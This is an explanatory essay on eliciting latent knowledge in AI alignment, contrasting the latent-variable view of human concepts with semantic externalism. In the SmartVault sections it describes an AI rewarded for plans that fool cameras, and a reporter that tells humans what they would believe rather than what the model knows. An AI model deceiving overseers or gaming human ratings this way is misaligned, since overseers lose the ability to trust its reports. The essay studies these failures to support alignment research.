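# Semantic externalism and the latent-variable view of human concepts in eliciting latent knowledge

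## What is the disagreement about?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A trained model may carry information about the world that its users cannot check, and the problem is to get the model to report that information truthfully when asked. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center.

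People ask questions in ordinary words, such as "diamond" and "room", but an AI model that predicts the world much better than they do may not use the categories those words name. The disagreement is about which answers would then count as correct. On the latent-variable view, a human concept is a variable inside a person's own model of the world and may match nothing outside it. According to semantic externalism, a concept is about whatever in the world explains its use, even if people describe that thing wrongly.

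### World models and latent variables

A world model is whatever a person or a machine uses to predict observations. Christiano and colleagues picture it as a Bayes net, which is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first, which is called its "parent" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Models*, 2018). A variable without parents has a probability for each of its values. Any other variable has a table that gives these probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.

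Take a guard who watches a diamond through a camera, and give the guard's model three variables:

- D: the diamond is on the pedestal.
- T: someone has tampered with the camera.
- V: the screen shows a diamond.

Arrows run from D to V and from T to V. Suppose the guard thinks there is a 1% chance that the diamond has gone and, independently, a 1% chance of tampering. A sound camera shows what is there, and a tampered one always shows a diamond. The probability of any complete state of affairs is then a product:

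P(D, T, V) = P(D) × P(T) × P(V | D, T)

Now the guard looks up and sees a diamond on the screen. Either the diamond is there, which has probability 0.99 whatever the state of the camera, or it is gone and the camera is showing a false image, which has probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Looking at the screen therefore lowers the chance that the diamond is gone from one in a hundred to 0.0001 / 0.9901, or about one in ten thousand. The guard has reasoned correctly and is now nearly certain that the diamond is there, even though the screen would look the same after a successful theft.

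D and T are latent variables, which means the guard never observes them and can only infer them from V. Most of what people think about is also latent. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) points out that eyes receive light and ears receive vibrations, and people infer trees, rocks and cars from these. Atoms are latent too, since no reasoner, however good, could work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

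The Bayes net is a simplified picture of how brains and large neural networks reason. Christiano and colleagues expect any real model to reason in a messier way, with shortcuts and several methods at once. They keep the simple picture because some real models might sometimes reason like a Bayes net, and because they don't want to rely on a training method that fails even in this simple case.

### The SmartVault

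*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room on camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated thief, so the owner has an AI operate them. The AI's main component is the predictor, a trained model that takes in the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record next. People look at predicted footage and judge whether the outcome looks good, and a second model learns to predict those judgments. The AI searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted footage the second model rates highly.

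Nothing in this loop checks the diamond itself, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a good fake, or feeds a false picture to the camera, gets the same mark as a plan that keeps thieves out. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) retells the scenario with a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The human rater sees a diamond and marks the run as a success, so training pushes the AI towards helping thieves tape up photographs.

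More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, partly because a capable enough system may find plans that get past any set of sensors, and partly because the owner would then be buying cameras to guard against the security system itself.

But the predictor is another source of information. If it correctly forecasts that the screen will show a diamond because a thief is about to tamper with the camera, then its internal state must represent the tampering somewhere. The guard gives T a probability of 1%. The predictor has the same footage but models the effects of the actions far more accurately, so it may assign T a probability close to 1. The proposal is therefore to attach a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

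Only humans can supply the answers used to train the reporter, and they sometimes can't tell which answer is right. A first approach is to train it on easy cases. Developers let a weak AI run the vault, so that human labellers can follow everything that happens and easily spot any tampering. They hope that a reporter that learns to answer correctly in these cases will still do so when a stronger AI takes over.

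Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out about the world, converts it into values for the human's variables, and reads the answer off those. The human simulator ignores nearly all of that. It takes only the footage and the actions, which are what a human would see, works through the human's own inference, and gives the conclusion the human would have reached. Here is how the two would answer the question about the pedestal:

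| What happens | Human's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the diamond stays put | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief hangs a crude picture over the lens and takes it | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the footage is flawless | None in training; a human would put "yes" | No | Yes |

Only the first three rows can appear in the training set, and there the two columns are identical. Both reporters therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so the labels don't favour either one. If the labellers make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake while the direct translator is penalised for giving the correct answer.

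Better labels can rule out some reporters, but they don't break the tie. If a person operates the vault, sets up a trick that onlookers would miss, and labels the result knowing what they did, a reporter that simulates an onlooker will get those cases wrong. But Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter could instead simulate the best possible human reasoner, who checks for every trick a human operator might have thought of. That reporter matches the new labels as well as the direct translator does, yet it still fails when the AI exploits something no human understands. Their example is an unfamiliar fact about transistors that lets an attacker corrupt the camera's memory.

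A preference for simple reporters probably favors the direct translator when the predictor is small, because the translator needs only some rules for converting between variables, while the human simulator has to contain a whole human world model. But the conversion rules may grow with the predictor while the human model stays the same size, so the simulator could be simpler when the predictor is large enough.

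### Ontology mismatch

The direct translator is only as well defined as the conversion rules it uses. Christiano and colleagues give a small example in which a human has one variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a variable for each point in space, and the value at (x, y, z) records what is there.

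This is an ontology mismatch, meaning that two world models describe the same world with different variables. It is harmless here because a short program can search the coordinates for the diamond, check which of the human's options covers that location, and set the human's variable to match. If the diamond is very far away, the program returns "out of the country".

This example is an easy case, however, because the predictor's map already has entries that amount to "diamond", and only the description of places differs. If an AI thought only in terms of atoms, it would have no such entries, and the program would also have to determine which arrangements of atoms are the diamond. An AI's concepts could also be coarser than ours. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-range forecasts from alien principles of sociology that never refer to what any individual believes or wants,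 so it is unclear where in the AI's model to find the answer to a question about one person's beliefs.

They doubt that real cases will be even this tidy. They worry most about a mismatch in which the AI's variables are neither finer nor coarser versions of human ones and people have no good language for them. In the large language models of 2021, they saw some internal computations they could recognise and many they could not. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the full document, describes the core difficulty in these terms, as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

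For a mismatch of that kind there will be many candidate mappings, and several may agree with every label in the training set. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that they have "no precise way to specify" what the converting functions should do, or even why we should expect such functions to exist. They proceed without a specification because the failures they study are blatant. If the diamond is in a thief's pack and the reporter's answer places it on the pedestal, the answer is clearly wrong, and no theory is needed to see this. That seems a sensible way to start looking for flaws in training methods, but it leaves the correct mapping undefined.

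### Two standards for a correct answer

A developer can tell whether a training method worked only by comparing, at least in principle, the reporter's answers with the correct ones. So before asking how to train a truthful reporter, the developer needs to know what makes an answer in human words true when the AI describes the world in other terms. Semantic externalism and the latent-variable view each offer a standard.

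Under the latent-variable standard, the words of the question refer to a variable in the human's world model, such as the guard's D. An answer is correct if it gives the value this variable takes when the AI's state is mapped into the human's model in a way that preserves the variable's role. A variable's role is how it depends on other variables and which observations it helps to predict.

That wording is a reconstruction that draws on work on the pointers problem, which is the problem of saying what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to the latent variables in someone's world model. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth asks what "correspondence" would mean here and leaves the question open. Christiano and colleagues, who regard the pointers problem as essentially the same as their own mapping problem, do not settle it either. The phrase about preserving a role is an attempt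 to answer the question, and it most resembles a formal sketch in a review posted beneath Wentworth's essay. In that sketch, the human's basic model stays fixed, and every richer model of the world comes with a map into it. The map has to send the richer model's starting state to the human model's starting state, and it has to respect how states change and produce observations. How good a state of the richer model is then depends only on which state of the human's model it maps to.

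The externalist standard starts from semantic externalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* describes this as the view that what goes on inside a person's body does not always determine the content of that person's thoughts. The view is best known from Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth story. Under the externalist standard, an answer is correct if it is true of the referent, which is the thing, stuff or kind fixed by the human's causal contact with the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* includes dealings with other people, as well as with nature, in that contact.

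The latent-variable standard and the human simulator both give the human's model a central place, but they differ in the last row of the table, so accepting the standard does not mean defending the simulator. The human simulator sets D to whatever the guard would conclude from the screen, while the latent-variable standard uses the value of D given everything the predictor has worked out, including the theft.

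## What does it mean to say that human concepts are latent variables?

The latent-variable standard relies on a map that preserves a variable's role, but so far "role" has only a loose meaning. The view behind this standard comes from an argument about values rather than answers. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth asks what an AI would need to know to give people what they want. This is hard because what people want depends on variables in their own models of the world, and an AI may have no such variables.

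### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth replaces the human with an idealised agent who has a causal network like the guard's and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Expected utility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, is the average of these numbers over the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the action. In symbols:

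EU(a) = Σₓ P(X = x | do(A = a)) × u(x)

Here a is an action and X stands for all the variables in the agent's model. Each x is a complete assignment of values to those variables, and the sum runs over all these assignments. P is the agent's own probability distribution, and u(x) is the utility of x. do(A = a) means that the agent sets the action by choice, so the action can change the probabilities of its effects but not of its causes.

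Most of what u depends on is latent, because people mostly care about things they can only infer. For example, suppose the diamond is worth 100 to the guard if it is on the pedestal and nothing if it is gone. A salesman offers the guard a lock that cuts the chance of theft from 1% to 0.1%, and a gadget that makes the screen always show the diamond. Each costs 0.5.

| Choice | Chance the diamond is there | Chance the screen shows it | Expected utility if the guard values the diamond | Expected utility if the guard values the picture |
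|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 0.99 | 0.9901 | 99.0 | 99.01 |
| Buy the lock | 0.999 | 0.99901 | 99.4 | 99.40 |
| Buy the gadget | 0.99 | 1 | 98.5 | 99.50 |

Whether a guard buys the lock or the gadget depends on whether he values the diamond or the picture. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) makes the same point about artificial agents. Ring and Orseau had argued that an agent whose utility depends on its observations will tamper with them. To prevent this, the paper defines utility in terms of the model of the environment that the agent learns.

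The 99.4 in the table is still only an estimate, and the guard cares about whether the diamond will actually be there, not about the estimate. Wentworth gives the example of a person who went missing ten years ago. Someone can want that person to be living happily somewhere, even if they never find out whether it's true.

Now an AI with a much better model tries to help. If it calculates with the human's model, its plans will contain the human's mistakes. If it uses its own model, that model may not contain the variables that u takes as inputs. A more accurate human model doesn't solve this problem. People usually measure a model's accuracy by how well it predicts observations, but here the latent variables need to be accurate, and their accuracy is undefined until someone says what they correspond to.

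Two models can agree on every prediction and still differ in their latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell's *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* (2024) gives the example of a biased die, which one person might model as having an unknown bias and another as a series of rolls with complicated correlations. For a simpler case, suppose one forecaster thinks a coin has a fixed but unknown chance b of landing heads, and starts by treating every value of b from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, this forecaster gives the next toss a chance of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. A second forecaster uses the rule (h + 1)/(n + 2) directly, with no variable b in the model. No sequence of tosses could favour one forecaster over the other, but the question "Is the coin fair?" is about b, which only the first forecaster's model includes.

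A good translation exists in this case because b is the share of heads in a very long run of tosses, and the second forecaster also has expectations about long runs. Wentworth wants to know when such a translation exists in general and what makes it the right one.

### Valuing what no one computes

The formula sums over every possible state of the world, which is far too much for a brain to compute. Wentworth's answer is lazy evaluation, a programmer's term for computing a value only when it is needed. A world model can be like a short program that generates variables on demand. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a few lines of code that define the factorial of n in terms of the factorial of n − 1. The code describes an endless chain of variables, but a computer running it calculates only the ones it needs. Similarly, a person can have one general model of a human being and apply it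 to a particular stranger only when thinking about that stranger.

Choosing also takes less work than the formula suggests. In a comment beneath a later essay by Abram Demski, Wentworth considers a utility that is a sum of separate terms, u = f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + f₃(X₃) + … If a decision affects only X₃, then the difference between options a and b is

EU(a) − EU(b) = E[f₃(X₃) | do(a)] − E[f₃(X₃) | do(b)]

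where E is the agent's expected value. All the other terms cancel. Someone ordering lunch can therefore ignore the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai and still value it. Wentworth thinks people probably never evaluate their values at all, and only ever compare options that differ in fairly simple ways.

A person can care about, or ask about, something they have never estimated. This matters for ELK because the correct answer to a question can't simply be what the human already believes, since they may have no belief about it. It also means an AI can't infer people's values from their behaviour alone. Choices depend on people's estimates, and only on estimates of things they think they can affect, so even a perfectly rational person's choices would leave most of their values undetermined.

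*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) formally defines variables of this kind. It treats a person's ontology as a function λ that takes a complete course of events ξ and returns a number for how strongly each feature ω is present. The value of the course of events is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by how good the feature is. The features are idealised, so the human may be unable to compute them. This cleanly separates a variable's value from the human's estimate of it. But λ takes what actually happens as input, so the definition assumes the link between world and concept that Wentworth wanted someone to explain.

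### Only in the head, or pointing out of it?

Nothing so far settles whether a concept is only an internal variable or is also supposed to stand for something outside the head. If it is only an internal variable, "Is the diamond there?" is a question about D in the guard's head, where its only value is the guard's estimate. The guard could then be wrong only by reasoning badly, and the human simulator would be the ideal reporter. If D is also supposed to stand for a condition of the vault, the guard's estimate can be mistaken however well the guard reasons.

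A few of Wentworth's sentences suggest that concepts are only internal. *The Pointers Problem* calls talk of one's values actually being satisfied a "type error", the programming term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing. Wentworth's reason is that values make sense within a person's world model but not necessarily outside it.

The rest of the essay is hard to reconcile with that. Wentworth insists that people care about the actual state of the world, and says that latent variables seem, to the person who has them, like real things to learn about. The essay defines the pointers problem as the question of which real-world things, if any, the variables point to. It also gives an example where the pointing works: the concept "tree" points to a pattern that occurs in many places on Earth. An alien or an AI with a radically different world model could notice the same pattern and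 work out that examining one tree gives information about others, so the pattern's predictive power is not an artifact of the human model. Wentworth does say that some latent variables, such as those for ghosts, correspond to nothing, but this is a claim about some concepts, not about what concepts are.

*How We Picture Bayesian Agents* says that an agent's wiring gives its observation and action variables a fixed connection to the world, but that no rule requires its latent variables to match anything. One could program an agent to believe it lives in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and then connect it to a light sensor and a motor in an office. It would make terrible predictions but still be a valid Bayesian agent. Wentworth and Lorell nonetheless find it an interesting empirical fact that most human latent variables do seem to correspond to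 things in the world, and they hope their work on natural latents will explain why.

Wentworth's considered view is that concepts are internal variables that are supposed to refer to things outside the head, which leaves externalists less to object to. Both sides accept that a concept is usually about something outside the head and that the person who has the concept can be wrong about that thing. They disagree about what determines which thing the concept refers to. Wentworth thinks it is a match between the structure of the person's model and a structure in the world, while externalists think it depends at least partly on the person's surroundings and history.

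### Useful tools or things that exist

Wentworth took the name "pointers problem" from Demski, an alignment researcher, who replied in 2021 with an essay called *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*. Demski thinks that "latent variable" is ambiguous. Suppose five symptoms tend to occur together. A model can link every symptom to every other, or it can explain the pattern by linking each symptom to one hidden variable. If each symptom is simply present or absent, an unrestricted table of their joint probabilities needs 31 numbers, while a model with one yes-or-no hidden variable needs only 11 (one for the hidden variable and two for each symptom).

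Using a hidden variable as a practical tool is justified if the model with it fits about as well as one without it and is shorter or faster to run. Demski guesses that evolution used similar criteria for the brain. But someone who takes the model literally also accepts an extra fact, the value of the hidden variable, which could in principle differ between two people with exactly the same five symptoms.

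Demski's example is depression. Many psychologists believe it is a set of phenomena that strongly reinforce one another, though people talk as if it were a hidden variable behind the symptoms. People who couldn't hold such a detailed picture in mind might still want to eliminate depression, and they might have an AI that modelled all the details but had no variable for depression. The AI should be able to help more than any human could. It wouldn't help by merely convincing everyone that depression was cured, and it would do poorly if it used the crude human model. A reporter faces the same difficulty, because the question "Is this patient still depressed?" doesn't obviously correspond to any part of what the AI knows.

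Psychologists who design tests have argued about this ambiguity for a long time. Their latent variables are traits such as intelligence or extraversion, which they infer from answers to test questions. The models assume that once the trait θ is fixed, the answers x₁ to xₙ are independent of one another:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | θ) = P(x₁ | θ) × … × P(xₙ | θ)

In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden distinguish three views of the latent variable θ. Operationalists regard it as a name for a weighted total of the scores, constructivists as a product of the human mind, and realists as something that exists whether or not anyone measures it. They argue that only realism makes sense of how people use the models. If θ were just a total, then in a test with questions a, b and c, a and b would measure one thing and b and c another, and nobody could propose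 that the whole test measures a single trait.

Their main argument is about error. Suppose a researcher concludes that John is more intelligent than Jane because he scores higher on an intelligence test. Under the model, this conclusion could be false, and we can even calculate the probability that it is. But the researcher can only be wrong if there is a true ranking of John and Jane. Borsboom and colleagues don't think Bayesian statistics avoids this commitment. A Bayesian spreads a total probability of one over the possible values of θ, which leaves no probability for θ having no value.

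The argument from error also applies to the guard, who sees a diamond on the screen and puts the chance of theft at one in ten thousand. That probability makes sense only if D has a true value that the screen might misrepresent. This is good evidence that people who use latent variables intend them to refer to things outside their own minds.

Borsboom and colleagues are clear that a latent-variable model can fit the data well even if the variable doesn't exist. They cite a demonstration in which people tossed coins and a statistician treated the tosses as answers to a test. The results fit a standard latent-variable model perfectly, though no trait produced them. A good fit also doesn't show what kind of thing the variable is. The averages and correlations that support five personality factors, which everyone has to some degree, would support six distinct personality types equally well.

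Some latent variables don't need a realist reading. Socioeconomic status is a summary of income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise improves someone's status rather than resulting from it. An AI that knew the ingredients could compute the summary and would miss no further fact. Borsboom and colleagues ask in a footnote whether the official criteria for mental disorders measure an underlying condition or define one by adding up symptoms, and they call the question neglected. For depression, the answer determines whether the AI in Demski's example is missing a fact or only a formula.

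A year later, the same three psychologists moved even closer to externalism in *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004). They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They contrast this emphasis on reference and causality with the usual emphasis on meaning and correlation. Replication Index's *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024) complains that many psychologists are still uncomfortable with unobserved variables, and that Revelle, an award-winning personality psychologist, compared them to the Easter bunny in 2023.

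### Tracking the truth by human lights

One response to the depression case is to treat the two world models as two languages and look for the most faithful translation between them. Demski, who attributes this approach to Wentworth, considers it close but not quite right. There may be no good translation, in which case an AI should fail gracefully instead of acting on the least bad one. Demski also sees no strong reason why the people being helped should want a translation for its own sake.

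Demski proposes that people should want the AI's estimate of the variable to track its true value, as judged from within their own model, so they need to believe that the two are robustly correlated. A correlation between the AI's estimate and their own isn't enough, because an AI could achieve that by fooling them.

The latent-variable view lets people trust an AI over themselves without adopting its concepts. Demski imagines a psychiatrist who also has a doctorate in research psychology, a philosophy degree and a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression that has led to better treatments. Most people would trust this person's diagnosis over their own, even if they couldn't follow the theory.

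The guard can make the same judgement with numbers. Suppose the guard has studied how the developers built the reporter and believes that it gives one wrong answer in a million, whatever the camera shows. The screen shows a diamond, so the odds are about 9,900 to 1 that the diamond is there. Then the reporter answers that the diamond is gone. That answer is about a million times more likely if the diamond is gone than if it is there, so the odds become roughly 100 to 1 in favour of theft. If the guard thought the reporter gave one wrong answer in a thousand, the odds would still be about 10 to 1 that the diamond was there. In both cases, the guard uses only their own model, with the reporter added as another instrument.

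Wentworth agrees, in a comment beneath the essay, that people will ultimately have to use this approach at some level. But it is incomplete as a standard for correct answers. The guard may be wrong to trust the reporter, and a guard who had mistaken a human simulator for a direct translator would be just as satisfied. Demski's test covers when a person has reason to accept an answer. It assumes that the variable has a true value, and doesn't specify what determines that value when the AI's model has no such variable.

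### Defining a thing by its role

Philosophers of science worked on a similar problem for terms like "electron", since people also learn about electrons only through their effects. In 1929 Frank Ramsey showed how to state a theory without its theoretical terms. One replaces each term with a blank and claims that some set of things fills all the blanks at once. David Lewis built on this in 1970 to define the terms, so that "electron" names whatever fills the electron blank. If nothing fits perfectly, the term can still name the closest fit, as long as it is close enough.

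In the guard's case, the theory would be that the vault has some condition that makes a working camera show a diamond, that a thief can end, and that tampering with the camera doesn't affect. D names that condition. A variable defined this way gets its meaning from its place in a person's model but still refers to something outside the person, and Wentworth needs both.

This view faces a well-known objection, which Max Newman raised in 1928 against a similar proposal by Bertrand Russell. If any arrangement of objects, however artificial, can fill the blanks, and there are enough objects, then something will nearly always fill them. So a role narrows down what could fill it only if the candidates are limited in some way.

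Ten years before Christiano and colleagues described ELK, de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) turned the idea of matching roles into a calculation. It considers a single agent that replaces its own world model. An agent whose model uses only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which the model represents as the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, leaving the agent unable to tell what its goal requires. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

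The proposed solution is a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. The agent can then score a new state s by U(φ(s)), where U is the utility function on old states. The map may be uncertain, assigning each new state a probability distribution over old states. To choose φ, de Blanc also introduces a map from old states to new ones, and looks for the pair of maps that lets each model best substitute for the other. If a state is translated from one model into the other, the second model predicts the effect of an action, and that prediction is translated back, the result should match the first model's direct prediction. The two models should also agree about what the agent's sensors will show. De Blanc measures the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and picks the maps with the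 smallest total. This criterion also limits the candidate maps, as Newman's objection requires, because the new model's predictions are already fixed and an arbitrary map will usually contradict them.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. A computer search from ten random starting points found several candidate maps. The best one matched each end, and each square next to an end, to its counterpart in the old corridor. It matched the middle square to the two old inner squares with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The agent's goal carried over, since only the right-hand square received a utility of 1.

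An agent on the middle square knows exactly where it is. If someone who still believed in four squares asked whether it was on the second square, the map would give a probability of about one half, and no further information would change that. A number between 0 and 1 can therefore mean either that the AI doesn't know or that the human's question doesn't quite fit the world, and a good reporter would have to tell people which. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

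Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, wrote the formal sketch in the review beneath Wentworth's essay. Kosoy notes that Wentworth's problem is similar to de Blanc's, but treats the human as still learning. The human has many hypotheses about how the world works, and the sketch maps these richer models into the human's fixed model, the basic ontology. If ι is this interpretation map and r gives the reward for each state in the basic ontology, the reward of a state s in a richer model is r(ι(s)).

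De Blanc accepts the nearest fit, but Kosoy requires the map to respect the basic ontology exactly. An exact map is feasible only because the basic ontology is vague. For each state and action, it gives a range of permitted probabilities rather than a single number. For example, if it allowed the hourly chance of theft to be anything up to 10%, hypotheses that put the chance at 1% and at 5% could both map into it. This would make it less puzzling that people define their values in a model that is wrong, because the basic ontology, which is fixed, specifies so little and the hypotheses contain the detail.

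Kosoy wants the AI to use the human's starting probabilities as well as the human's rewards, so that its behaviour looks rational from the human's point of view. The AI can still do better than the human because it has other sources of information and ways of acting, including a computer that in effect lets it consider richer hypotheses.

### An exact standard

Together, these proposals make the latent-variable standard precise. Kosoy's proposal provides a one-way map from the AI's rich model to the human's simple one. Adding a map back would mostly penalise the human model for lacking detail, which no choice of map can fix. De Blanc's proposal provides the search for the best approximate fit, and Lewis's adds the condition that the best fit must also be good enough.

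Let s be a state in the AI's model, and let φ(s) give the probabilities of the human's states when the AI's state is s. Write T(s, a) for the state, or the probabilities of states, that a model predicts after action a, and O(s) for the observations it predicts. The mismatch of a map is

M(φ) = Σₛ d(O_AI(s), O_H(φ(s))) + Σₛ Σₐ d(φ(T_AI(s, a)), T_H(φ(s), a))

where d measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and the subscripts mark the AI's model and the human's. The first part is small if the translated state leads the human to expect the right observations. The second is small if it makes no difference whether one predicts the effect of an action first and translates afterwards, or the other way round. The actions include every action the human's model covers, whether or not anyone takes it.

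The variable best keeps its role under the map with the smallest mismatch, φ*. The correct probability that a human variable Q has the value q is then

P(Q = q) = Σₛ P_AI(s) × φ*(q | s)

where P_AI(s) is the AI's probability for the state s, given everything it knows, and φ*(q | s) is the probability of q once φ* has translated s. If even φ* has a large mismatch, the question has no correct answer in the human's terms.

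The hardest row of the SmartVault table is a good test. A thief has taken the diamond and corrupted the camera by some trick with its transistors that no human understands. The map has to send this state to one of the guard's, and the candidates differ in what they would lead the guard to expect:

| Action | What the AI predicts the guard will see | Guard expects, if the diamond is there and the camera is sound | Guard expects, if the diamond is gone and the camera is tampered with | Guard expects, if the diamond is gone and the camera is sound |
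|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the screen | Diamond | Diamond | Diamond | Empty pedestal |
| Install a new camera and look | Empty pedestal | Diamond | Empty pedestal | Empty pedestal |
| Walk into the vault | Empty pedestal | Diamond | Empty pedestal | Empty pedestal |

Only "gone, with a tampered camera" matches on all three counts, so the correct answer is that the diamond is gone. The guard doesn't need to know anything about transistors, because the guard's model already includes the possibility that someone has tampered with the camera. A human simulator gives the wrong answer because it uses only the top row.

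A guard who had never thought of tampering would have only two states to choose from, "there" and "gone". "There" matches the AI's predictions once and "gone" matches them twice, so "gone" still wins if all three actions count equally. If the score gave enough extra weight to the screen, "there" would win and the standard would agree with the human simulator. The result therefore depends on the weights, which the formula doesn't specify.

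A harder choice is how much of the guard's model to count as part of D's role. The guard's 1% probability of tampering is an opinion about thieves, not part of what "tampering" means. If the role included it, the AI's knowledge that a thief is about to tamper with the camera would count as a mismatch. The more beliefs the role includes, the more likely it is that nothing in the world fits it. Kosoy's division between a vague fixed ontology and detailed hypotheses would solve this if there were a rule for which beliefs belong on which side, but Kosoy's sketch doesn't give one. Including too little is just as bad. If the guard's model includes only how diamonds look, a good glass copy on the pedestal fills the role as well as the diamond did.

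## What does externalism say a concept refers to?

A good glass copy can match everything the guard knows about diamonds, and most people would still say it isn't a diamond. Externalists take this reaction seriously. They hold that the guard's question is about diamonds partly because of the stones that miners, jewellers and customers have called "diamonds", nearly all of which the guard has never seen.

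Philosophers developed externalism in the 1970s in opposition to the idea that each word comes with a description and refers to whatever fits it. Lewis's way of defining terms by their roles is related to that idea but more sophisticated. Externalists mainly use thought experiments in which they keep everything in a speaker's head the same, change something outside it, and ask what the speaker is now talking about.

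### Names and chains of use

All that many people know about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, imagines that an unknown man called Schmidt really found the proof and that Gödel stole it. If "Gödel" referred to whoever fits these people's beliefs, they would have been talking about Schmidt. Kripke thinks it is obvious that they would have been talking about Gödel and saying something false about him. The theft would change who fits their beliefs without changing the beliefs themselves or whom the name refers to.

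In Kripke's alternative, a chain of use connects a name to its bearer. Parents name a baby, and the name spreads from speaker to speaker. Someone far down the chain can refer to that person without being able to describe the person correctly or remember where they heard the name. If the name had reached the same speaker through a chain that began with a different baby, the speaker would be referring to someone else, even with exactly the same beliefs.

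The chain continues only if each person who picks up a name intends to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark starts a new chain. Kripke also allows exceptions in which a description does fix the referent, as when the police introduce "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever committed certain murders.

In the SmartVault example, the owner's phrase "the diamond" works much like a name, because it refers to one particular stone. If a thief replaced that stone with another genuine diamond of the same size, the owner's diamond would still be gone.

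### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about general words in his 1975 essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"*. He imagines a distant planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours, but a different liquid fills its lakes and falls as rain. The liquid has a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the English speakers of Twin Earth call it "water".

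In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Putnam imagines Oscar, a typical speaker on Earth at that time, and a counterpart on Twin Earth who has the same beliefs, feelings and inner monologue. Only the liquid around them differs. Putnam concludes that Oscar's word "water" referred to H₂O and his counterpart's to XYZ, even though neither man could have known it. If Oscar had visited Twin Earth, pointed at a lake and said "That's water", he would have been wrong.

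Putnam argues that when chemists analysed water, they discovered what it had been all along and did not give the word a new meaning. His argument depends on what people intend when they teach a word by pointing. Someone who points at a glass and says "This is water" means that other things count as water if they are the same liquid as what is in the glass, and as most of what people around them call water. It may take a great deal of science to find out whether two samples are the same liquid.

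Putnam distinguishes two ways to understand this kind of teaching, with W standing for any possible world:

(1) x in W is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the stuff that people call "water" in W.

(2) x in W is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the stuff people call "water" in the actual world.

Under (1), XYZ would be water in any world where people called it that. Putnam argues for (2), which makes "water" a little like "here" or "I", since its referent depends on where the speaker is. It follows, as Kripke had already noticed, that if water is H₂O, it couldn't have been anything else, even though people could learn that it is H₂O only by investigation. Nobody could have found the referent of "water" just by studying Oscar's idea of water.

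### Experts and communities

The argument also works without chemistry. Putnam says he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of each is the same, roughly that of a common deciduous tree. Still, he refers to elms when he says "elm". Now suppose that people on Twin Earth use the two words the other way round. Putnam's duplicate there has the same vague idea in his head but means beeches when he says "elm". The two men refer to different trees because the people around them use the word differently.

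Putnam describes a division of linguistic labour. Some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and a few can test whether a ring is really gold. The wearers can use the word "gold" without knowing the test because they rely on the people who do. Raatikainen's *In Defense of Semantic Externalism* (2020) accepts the example but prefers Kripke's explanation, in which a word's referent depends on the earlier speakers who passed the word down, not on present-day experts. The choice between these explanations matters if the leading expert is an AI. If today's experts settled what "elm" refers to, an AI that had replaced the botanists could make its own answers correct by changing how it used the word.

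In 1979, Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to thoughts. He imagined a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. The man comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh, but his doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body, sensations and private history, in a community where doctors and everyone else use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments that includes the one in his thigh. In that community his belief is true, but it isn't about arthritis, because nobody there has taught him that concept.

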